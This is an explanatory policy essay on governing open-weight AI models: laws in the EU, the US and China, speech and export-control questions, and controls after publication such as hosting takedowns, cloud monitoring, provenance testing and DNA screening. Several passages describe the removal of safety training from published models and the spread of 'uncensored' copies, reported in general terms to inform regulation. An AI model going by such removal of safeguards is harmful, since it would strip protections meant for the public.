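In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually and watches what happens before it publishes the weights. It might start with outside testers, then open the model to the public on its own servers, then let customers fine-tune it there. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing progressively larger versions over nine months.

The fine-tuning stage can be especially informative because the developer sees what people want to turn the model into. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using the stage to learn this would usually not restrict the training data. Blocking harmful examples would hide the behavior that the weights will make possible once published.

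A law could require developers to host a model on their own servers for a minimum period before publishing its weights, long enough for outsiders to test it. Moonshot kept Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers for only a short time before publishing the weights. A longer period would still miss some misuse, since a careful attacker has good reason to wait for the download rather than misuse the model while the developer is keeping logs.

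Some proposals would limit the release of the most capable models. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reject a simple choice between open and closed. Their later essay suggests stricter conditions for more advanced systems, with some weights available only to verified users for approved purposes. Vetting recipients works only if every one of them keeps the weights secure. Meta tried a version of this in February 2023, when it gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week later.

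### What is binding now

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it requires | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Models above 10^25 training operations | Testing and risk reduction | The Commission can order changes or restrict a model |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year | A public safety framework and a report on each new model | No |
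| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | No |
| White House accord | Companies that signed | Safety teams and outside auditors | No, it is voluntary |
| China's temporary registration | Exporters of listed technologies | Registration before export | Not by itself |

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. A developer must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties don't apply to a model under a free and open-source license if the developer publishes its weights and describes how it works. The European Commission interprets this exemption narrowly in its guidelines, which exclude, for example, licenses that forbid commercial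 use.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Even if they publish the weights, developers of these models must test them (including with adversarial methods), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The Act does not specify a tampering test. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, comes closer, because under it developers should build safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign can comply in another way, but it would have trouble explaining why it tested an open-weight model only in its unmodified form, which attackers are least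 likely to use.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw or recall a model, but this won't affect copies people have already downloaded.

Computing thresholds fit open-weight models badly. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At the speed that O'Brien and colleagues measured on their own H100s, that is about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half of the EU's threshold. EU law therefore probably didn't require the best-known tampering test, which was done on this model.

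The EU's law probably covers Kimi K3, but California's probably doesn't. The model has 104 billion parameters active for each token, and as a rule of thumb, training takes 6 operations per active parameter for each token. By that estimate, Kimi K3 would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after 16 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a large model. It would need about 160 trillion tokens to pass California's threshold. Reinforcement learning would bring the total closer to that threshold, but probably not above it.

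#### American states and the White House

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers publishing weights because it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills more than 50 people, and must summarize those assessments when they release a new model. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but it can't forbid a release because the assessment was alarming.

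New York's legislature passed a stronger bill that would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's before signing it in December 2025. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes a dispute in Massachusetts over how to enforce a frontier safety bill. Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent tests every six months and let the attorney general sue, while OpenAI endorsed one without those provisions.

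The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to open-weight models. Two weeks after the signing, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not released its AI framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. MacCarthy had written in August that the government's earlier voluntary safety review apparently excluded open-weight models. Several of the six companies publish weights, so their auditors could examine open releases if the terms allow it, but none of the six is a Chinese developer.

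MacCarthy considers the federal review voluntary in name only, because companies that don't cooperate risk export controls or some other intervention. That threat works best against American companies, which need the government's goodwill. Even a company that had complied for years would have no published rule to cite if officials changed their minds.

### China's new registration rule

China's government has both encouraged open weights and considered restricting them. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping urging an audience in July to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Nine days earlier, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access. The options included barring public release of the companies'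 most advanced models.

On October 16, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Its notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), also required companies, with immediate effect, to register before transferring a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there. They must give the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected value. These requirements suit a sale to one customer better than the release of a file that anyone can download. Still, ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration for open releases within a week.

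The draft itself would go further. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the annex, exporters would need a license for a model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on public evaluations.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would qualify on size alone. The third test would cover an efficient model that falls below a computing threshold, though a developer might not know whether its model qualifies until the rankings come out.

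For open releases, the license would be close to a formality. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes a ministry spokesperson who promised automatic licenses that would let companies export almost as soon as they report. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, access through apps and websites, or lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

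Security is one of the stated reasons for the controls. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities. A general-purpose model can do some of both, and it isn't obvious when it would count as either kind of technology. The registration notice doesn't require a safety test.

China's separate rules for generative AI services require a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. Those rules cover services in China, and much of the assessment concerns political content.

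CNAS sees the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights, and its *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* considers what this could mean for other countries' control over their AI. As published, the draft would make licensing automatic, so developers could still release weights. But the government would receive notice of each major release and could later withdraw the automatic license without a new law. The public comment period ended on November 15.

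### The American dispute of 2026

Kimi K3's release on July 16 set off an argument in the United States over Chinese models. It performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and officials accused Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. The administration considered sanctions against those labs, and others proposed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios noted that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models.

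On July 24, technology companies responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and is used by the US military. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed it, as did more than 230 other companies and organizations, according to an essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Google and OpenAI joined a few days later, but Anthropic did not.

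In a statement from Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not affect the people he worries about, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to launch biological attacks. He instead wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

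The letter's signers and Amodei agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but disagreed about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks biology may favor the attacker, because someone could make a virus quickly while a vaccine takes years at best. In software, the advantage could vary by flaw, depending on how fast people install the fix. The signers' argument is strongest where defenders can act quickly, and neither side has shown that its view holds in general.

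Critics doubted Anthropic's motives. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Such rules could amount to regulatory capture, in which established companies obtain regulations that hurt their competitors. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses the company of just wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good, and notes that it has never released one.

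Anthropic stands to gain from stricter rules on open models, and Amodei acknowledged that it would gain from a ban. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, because people who run their own models buy chips. These interests are reasons to check each side's claims, but they don't settle whether a test is a good idea.

Whether a required pre-release test amounts to a hidden ban depends on what a model must do to pass. If its safeguards must be impossible to remove, every known open-weight model fails, and the test is a ban in practice. If the test instead measures how dangerous the model is after tampering, most models pass easily and only the most capable might fail. Amodei's statement says testing should determine whether open models pose more risk, but it doesn't define a passing result, which a law would have to do.

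A law requiring reviews would also need a consequence for failure. MacCarthy argues that reviews are ineffective unless the government bans models that fail. He responds to the objection that criminals would ignore such a ban by arguing that gun laws reduce harm without perfect compliance. Model weights, unlike guns, can be copied for free, so the comparison is limited. But a ban before publication could work better than a gun law if the developer obeys it, because the public would have no weights to copy.

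### Developers abroad

Many of the most capable open-weight models come from China. Hedlin names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8. American or European law can bind their developers only as far as those developers need something from America or Europe.

The EU AI Act formally covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. A company with European customers or offices has reason to comply, but one that only uploads a file and earns its money in China may decide that a fine would be hard to collect. MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of access to the American market, which would also give companies that do business there a reason to comply but might not influence those that only upload files.

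The United States could also use sanctions, but its main sanctions law prevents the president from restricting imports of "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked measures against TikTok, a Chinese-owned app. A developer or user of a Chinese model could argue that the exception also covers weights.

China's government is best placed to stop a Chinese release, so both Amodei and MacCarthy want an agreement with Beijing on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. An agreement could build on existing contacts. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September the US and China set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Agreeing on a common tampering test would be harder, because each side would have to trust the other's results or let foreign experts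 examine unreleased models.

### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts have applied it to computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a license to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999 but later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

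The government can sometimes restrict protected speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not burden much more speech than necessary. If a law targets the ideas themselves, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

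*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights differ from source code because they work mainly as instructions for a machine. People can read a program to learn how its author solved a problem, but nobody reads a model's billions of weights that way. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

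Another Lawfare essay argues the opposite, that language models are close to pure speech because developers make them out of human expression and they produce more of it. It would therefore apply strict scrutiny to laws regulating them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's output often isn't a message from any person. For example, ChatGPT could rank Paul McCartney above the other Beatles even if everyone at OpenAI disagreed. The reply doesn't claim that weights have no First Amendment protection.

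The kind of duty the law imposes probably matters as much as whether weights count as speech. Requiring a developer to run a test restricts speech only briefly. Requiring the developer to publish the results compels speech, which raises a separate constitutional question, though courts often uphold requirements to disclose facts. Requiring a license to publish carries the most legal risk, because courts are most suspicious when the government decides in advance what people may say.

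Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide. These protections could resemble those in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court if they wanted to block a film, and prove their case there. Under similar rules, a regulator of weights might have 60 days to object to a release, and would then need evidence that the altered model is dangerous. A good tampering test could provide that evidence.

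### What export controls can reach

American export rules generally don't apply to information that anyone can obtain freely. The government followed this principle in January 2025, when it proposed controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The forum post *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the rule exempted published weights. A developer would have needed a license to send its weights to a foreign company, but not to publish them. The government abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

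A control on published weights would be very hard to enforce, even though the exemption looks absurd. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of encryption software, including the email program PGP. PGP's supporters printed its source code in a book, shipped the book abroad legally and scanned it back into a computer. Model weights are too large for a book, but Kimi K3 fits on a pocket-sized drive.

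Export controls can work before weights are published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12 that it needed a license to export two of its models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. The same kind of order could prevent an American developer from openly releasing unpublished weights, since any public download reaches foreigners.

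An essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal, raises the main objection, that such controls would destroy open access because developers would have to verify the identity of everyone who downloads a model. It adds that export controls do little about misuse at home. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning controls that fail to achieve their aims and impose serious costs.

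Chip controls act even earlier. Amodei argues that China can't build models more powerful than American ones without American chips, so chip controls also slow the training of open-weight models that American law can't reach. The controls have probably helped American companies keep their lead. But Chinese developers have stayed only months behind, and the controls apply equally to developers who test carefully and those who don't test at all.

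### What restriction would cost

A strict rule would quickly affect researchers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Safety research would suffer too, because outsiders needed the weights to find the weaknesses in TAR and similar defenses. Existing models would remain available for such work, but they would become less useful as newer models developed different abilities and faults.

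Requirements before release could also reduce competition. Three providers account for about 88% of American enterprises' use of AI through paid programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for the open-weight developer Reflection. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalizing open weights would favor closed systems at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries. A fixed testing cost weighs most on small developers. A $2 million test would be a minor expense for Google but might end a university's project, so a threshold that exempts weaker models is very important.

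The harm to privacy is less direct. Hospitals and lawyers could keep using their current local models, but if newer open models stopped appearing, they would eventually have to choose between using an outdated model and sending their data to a provider. Even so, requirements before publication would intrude far less on users than a compulsory filter would.

Countries without a leading AI company have the most to lose if developers stop publishing weights. Most governments and universities can't build a leading model and, according to another essay in Just Security, will build on open ones. If American developers stopped publishing, these users would turn to Chinese models, so the United States would lose influence without making the technology scarcer. If China closed its models too, these users would depend on hosted services that a foreign government can interrupt, as happened to Anthropic's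 customers around the world in June.

How serious these drawbacks are depends on how many models a rule holds back and for how long. A 60-day test that only the few most capable models must take, and that most of them pass, would make researchers and businesses wait two months. The drawbacks of a permanent ban on models above a fixed level of capability would grow each year, as closed models moved further beyond that level and developers in other countries became able to reproduce the same abilities more cheaply.

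## What can still be controlled after publication?

Nobody can recall published weights, but a person who wants to cause harm with a model often needs something else, such as a download site, a rented server or laboratory supplies. Governments can regulate the companies that provide these, but they have much less control over someone who already has the weights and needs only their own computer.

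### How altered copies spread

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports finding 12,360 Hugging Face entries related to models with their safeguards removed, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were newly altered models and 8,164 were compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers. The rest were merged models and training data. An AI model sorted the entries and nobody checked its accuracy by hand, so the totals are approximate.

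Each newly altered model had about 2.4 compressed copies on average, mostly made by people other than its maker. The copies sit under separate accounts, in different file formats and on more than one site, so a model stays available even if its maker deletes it. People published about 89 newly altered models a month until a new tool automated the process in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

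WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, reports that in May Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with one popular technique alone, compared with about 600 in 2024.

It is harder to tell how many people use these models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. But the most popular, with 20 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that Mistral AI itself published without refusal training. The total therefore includes models that had no refusal training to remove. One person can also download the same model many times.

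Models altered to remove safety controls don't always comply with unsafe requests. 10a Labs cites a survey by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74% of such requests.

### What people do with them

There is little evidence of harm for most kinds of misuse. Sokhansanj explains that misuse of local models is hard to trace, so researchers have had to extrapolate from how people use AI in general. WYSU describes two cases, neither of which shows that a model made a crime possible. In one, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives for an attack on a skyscraper. In the other, a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls received a recommendation for a removal tool.

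10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend uncensored models. It classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as hacking and fraud. The others could serve legitimate or harmful ends. This is evidence of what some programmers want to do, but a public project may have no users, and serious criminals have little reason to publish theirs.

The evidence is much stronger for child sexual abuse images. *Harm without limits* (2026) comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to remove it. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. They describe open models as the "tool of choice" for offenders who make this material. For some of it, offenders use old abuse images of real victims to make new images of them.

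The number of AI-generated abuse videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that such totals depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, and that open video models became much more widely available in 2025. The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

These totals don't separate images made with open models from the rest. But IWF analysts also read offenders' forums, where people warn one another against cloud services because a provider could identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use such services. Monitoring by providers therefore deters these offenders from using cloud services, but local models give them an alternative.

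Abuse images are also a special case because the model's output is itself the harm. Someone who wants to release a virus or break into a hospital's network has to act outside the model, where other people may be able to stop them.

### What hosting sites can remove

*Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by Dries Buytaert, founder of the web software Drupal, proposes giving each party duties that match what it controls. Download sites would be responsible for the origin and integrity of files, companies for what their products are allowed to do, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to drunk driving, where the law sets limits for drivers and requires bars to hold a license. The approach works well when several parties are involved, but someone who uses an altered model alone at home may be the only one left to regulate.

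A site such as Hugging Face can delete a model, close an account or require people to identify themselves before they download. A law can compel it to do so because it is a known company. But Casper and colleagues report that large hosting sites struggle to identify models that break the sites' rules.

Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, so a site could remove many copies by acting against a few accounts. But one of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face with its 936 copies, and 10a Labs reports that versions of them still circulate. Another has published more than 26,000 models, only 6% of them uncensored, so closing that account would mostly remove ordinary models.

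A rough calculation shows why copies matter. Suppose a site finds and deletes 90% of altered files, and its chance of finding one copy doesn't depend on whether it has found another. A model that exists as a single file has a 10% chance of surviving. One prolific maker's 192 models led to about 1,800 compressed copies by other people, or roughly ten files per model including the original. The chance that at least one of ten files survives is:

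1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

A real search would often do better than this because copies tend to have similar names, but it would do worse if people began to disguise them.

People can also distribute the files in other ways. Many of the projects that 10a Labs found get their models from a different download service, and people can share files directly. The developer of one removal tool told NPR about efforts to keep it available if Hugging Face and similar sites take down altered models.

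Removing models from the best-known site would still deter people who look no further, but it would also affect legitimate users. Mishcon's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by a British law firm, explains that commercial models often refuse to help security testers attack a system, even with the system owner's written permission. The firm considers local open-weight models the only reliable way to do that work at present. A site could avoid much of this problem by removing models built for abuse images or fraud and leaving up those that merely refuse less.

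### What cloud companies can see

Mishcon points out that chips are scarce and physically traceable, while software can be copied at almost no cost. Most people who want to run the largest open-weight models have to rent chips, which gives cloud companies some control. They can check a customer's identity, keep payment records, respond to complaints and close accounts.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training very powerful models. The Biden administration left office without completing it.

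Running a model is much harder to notice than training one. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 TB, and an Nvidia H200 chip has 141 GB of memory. Two eight-chip servers would hold the model and leave enough memory to process conversations. At $5 per chip per hour, that costs $80 an hour, and many ordinary businesses rent as much. A cloud company would have to look at what the customer was doing to tell a drug researcher from someone planning an attack. Customers object to such monitoring for good reasons, and some rented chips can keep a customer's work encrypted even from the cloud company.

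Some hosts don't want to restrict their customers. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an altered model and sells access to it. A government could order that company to stop or to keep records, but it would have much more trouble controlling the 73 repackaged copies that other people have put on Hugging Face.

Controls on cloud companies also do nothing about small models. About 41% of the entries in the 10a Labs collection have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on many laptops. Monitoring the cloud can therefore help find misuse of the strongest open models, for as long as those need servers, but not people who make abuse images at home.

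### Whom a license binds

A license sets conditions for using a model. Meta's Llama licenses, for example, forbid uses such as developing weapons and exploiting children. Many other open-weight models have permissive licenses that allow almost any use.

A developer can enforce a license against someone it can identify and sue. A bank or software company will usually follow the terms because a lawsuit could cost it money and force it to withdraw a product, but anonymous users have much less to fear. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a military tool on an early Llama model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta called this use unauthorized but could not switch the model off.

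Copies also create a legal problem. In a discussion of disputes over AI outputs, Mishcon notes that terms of service don't bind people who never agreed to them. Someone who gets an altered model from a friend may never have accepted the developer's license. The developer could try to rely on copyright instead, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a computer rather than a person sets their values.

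### Tracing a model's origin

A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies a model or what it produces. Some programs add one to text as the model generates it, but a local user can choose a program that doesn't. Developers can also build a mark into the weights, such as by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. Casper and colleagues report that common changes such as fine-tuning and quantization can make current watermarks undetectable.

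Ancestry tests can work without a mark. Training normally starts from random numbers, so separately trained models have unrelated weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so an altered model still closely resembles the original. Comparing two models takes little computing. Casper and colleagues estimate that a family tree of everything on a site like Hugging Face would require millions of comparisons, which current methods can't manage. But checking whether a new upload descends from one of the 100 most popular models would take just 100 comparisons.

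The tests are less reliable for models that combine several parents, and for models trained on another model's answers, because those inherit none of its weights. A positive result shows only which model a file came from. The site would still have to test whether someone had removed the refusals, and the police would have to find out who did it.

A law could require developers to add watermarks and hosting sites to run ancestry tests. Neither practice appears to be common. Casper and colleagues found no mention of methods for tracing a model's origin in technical reports for the most popular open-weight language models and several image and video models.

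### How criminal law differs from a technical control

A technical control is meant to make an act impossible, or at least difficult. Criminal law leaves the act possible and punishes people who commit it. It works only if people fear being caught or want to obey the law, but nobody can remove it by editing a file.

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offense aimed at altered models. It will be a crime "to make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse (CSA) images, or for "facilitating the creation of" them. It will also be a crime to "possess, supply or offer to supply" such a thing, which the Act calls a "CSA image-generator". The offense clearly covers model weights, because a thing "includes a program, information in electronic form and a service". The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

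People have a defense if they can prove that they didn't know what they had and had no reason to suspect it. Someone who received the file without asking for it also has a defense, provided they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defenses cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the regulator of online services. A hosting site commits no offense by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. After a report from the IWF, a site could therefore have to remove a model or risk prosecution.

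Parliament has passed the Act, but this offense needs a separate order to bring it into force. The government's online copy of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the offense "prospective" on August 25, 2026.

The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offense is meant for people who optimize models to produce abuse images and will not criminalize AI developers. On that reading, a general image model isn't a CSA image-generator just because someone could misuse it. Making the images with any model is already a crime in Britain. The new offense matters most when the police find a specialized model but no images, because possessing the model alone was previously legal.

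The US and the EU had gone less far when the IWF reviewed the law in March 2026. No US federal law explicitly banned such models, and the EU was still negotiating a ban.

### Catching people who work offline

The police can't see someone generating images on a computer with no internet connection, but many offenders go online at some point to find a model, trade images or sell them. IWF analysts found 202 specialized models on one dark web forum in December 2025. Undercover officers can join such forums, and investigators can follow payments.

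Offenders can give themselves away by sharing the images they make. In May 2024 US federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make thousands of abuse images. They said he had sent some to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram, which reported him. If he had kept the images to himself, the police might never have learned about them. A judge later dismissed the charge of possessing them, because *Stanley v. Georgia* protects obscene material kept privately at home, but allowed the charge of producing them to go ahead.

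The British Act also lets border officers require a traveler to unlock a device if the officers reasonably suspect that it contains abuse material. A scan then compares the device's files with a police database of known images, which takes about 15 seconds. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent. The Home Office says 70% of them produced useful intelligence and a third of that intelligence was relevant to child protection, which would be about ten devices. The sample is small, and the Home Office doesn't explain how officers chose the travelers.

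The scan can't find an image that the police have never seen before, according to the Home Office factsheet. This is a serious gap for AI images, since a model can keep producing new ones. The police could add the fingerprints of known models to their database, but even a tiny change to a model would prevent a match.

A low chance of being caught weakens the threat of punishment. If one offender in a hundred served the full five years, the average would be about 18 days in prison per offender. Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity. A criminal penalty could still deter someone with a job and a family to lose, but it would do much less to deter someone who plans a mass killing and expects to die in it.

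### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

*The Open-Weight Problem* warns that there is typically no way to know whether someone is using a local model to plan a biological attack. But an attacker also needs biological material, and one way to get it is to order synthetic DNA. DNA manufacturers can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and refuse suspicious orders. These checks work the same way whether the customer got help from an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

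Many large manufacturers already do this. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world's capacity. Screening is voluntary in most countries. A US policy from 2024 would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

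In 2023, with the FBI's approval, MIT researchers ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. The pieces were legal to sell and harmless on their own, but the results suggest that many companies would miss a dangerous order.

AI can make screening harder by designing proteins that may work like a known toxin but have a different sequence. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening programs had missed many such designs. After their makers improved them, the programs caught an average of 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The researchers used computers to judge how likely the designs were to work and didn't make the proteins.

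This is one of the few cases where defenders found a weakness created by AI and mostly fixed it before anyone is known to have exploited it. Even perfect software would not be enough, because some companies don't screen and laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on site. A law could require sellers of both DNA and the machines to screen, which would be far easier than controlling every copy of a model. But a country that passed such a law would still depend on other countries to do the same.

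### Repairing software before attackers reach it

In computer security, defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software. Security researchers told NPR that companies doing this with the most advanced closed models may still be ahead of attackers who use open ones.

AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months gives a rough idea of how long this advantage lasts:

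time to spare = lag of open models − time to find the flaw − time to write the fix − time to install it

If the lag is five months and each of the three steps takes one month, defenders finish with two months to spare. If installation takes a year instead, as it may for hospital equipment, attackers have nine months to use the flaw. Publishing the fix can also help attackers, as Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox showed.

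Installing security fixes was already the weak point before modern AI. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and similar bodies. Better tools for finding flaws would not have prevented this, because the flaw was already known. Automatic updates and replacing old machines would have helped much more, and governments can require hospitals and power stations to do both.

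Mishcon recommends designing systems on the assumption that attackers have the same AI tools as defenders. Cryptographers have long made a similar assumption, that an attacker knows exactly how a code works, so they rely only on keeping the key secret. Mishcon also accepts that attackers have a lasting advantage, since they need only one flaw while defenders have to cover everything.

### Why defense may be too slow in biology

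A software company can send a fix to a billion devices in a day, but a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics, and people have to agree to take it. Amodei argued in the 2026 dispute that vaccines take years at best. The first Covid-19 vaccines came faster. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorized a vaccine in early December. But by the end of that year, countries had reported about 1.8 million deaths from the disease, and most of the world was still waiting for a dose.

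Governments and vaccine developers aim to have a vaccine within 100 days in the next pandemic. Even that could be too slow for a virus that spreads quickly. If infections doubled every week unchecked, they would grow about 16,000-fold in 14 weeks.

Some defenses work before scientists identify the virus. An N95 mask filters out at least 95% of fine airborne particles, whatever they carry, and better ventilation removes many of them from a room. Testing wastewater can reveal an outbreak before many people seek treatment, though testers usually have to look for particular germs. These measures would also help against natural pandemics, so they are worth having even if no one ever misuses a model. But governments have to buy the masks and improve the buildings before an attack, and many let their stockpiles run down after Covid-19.
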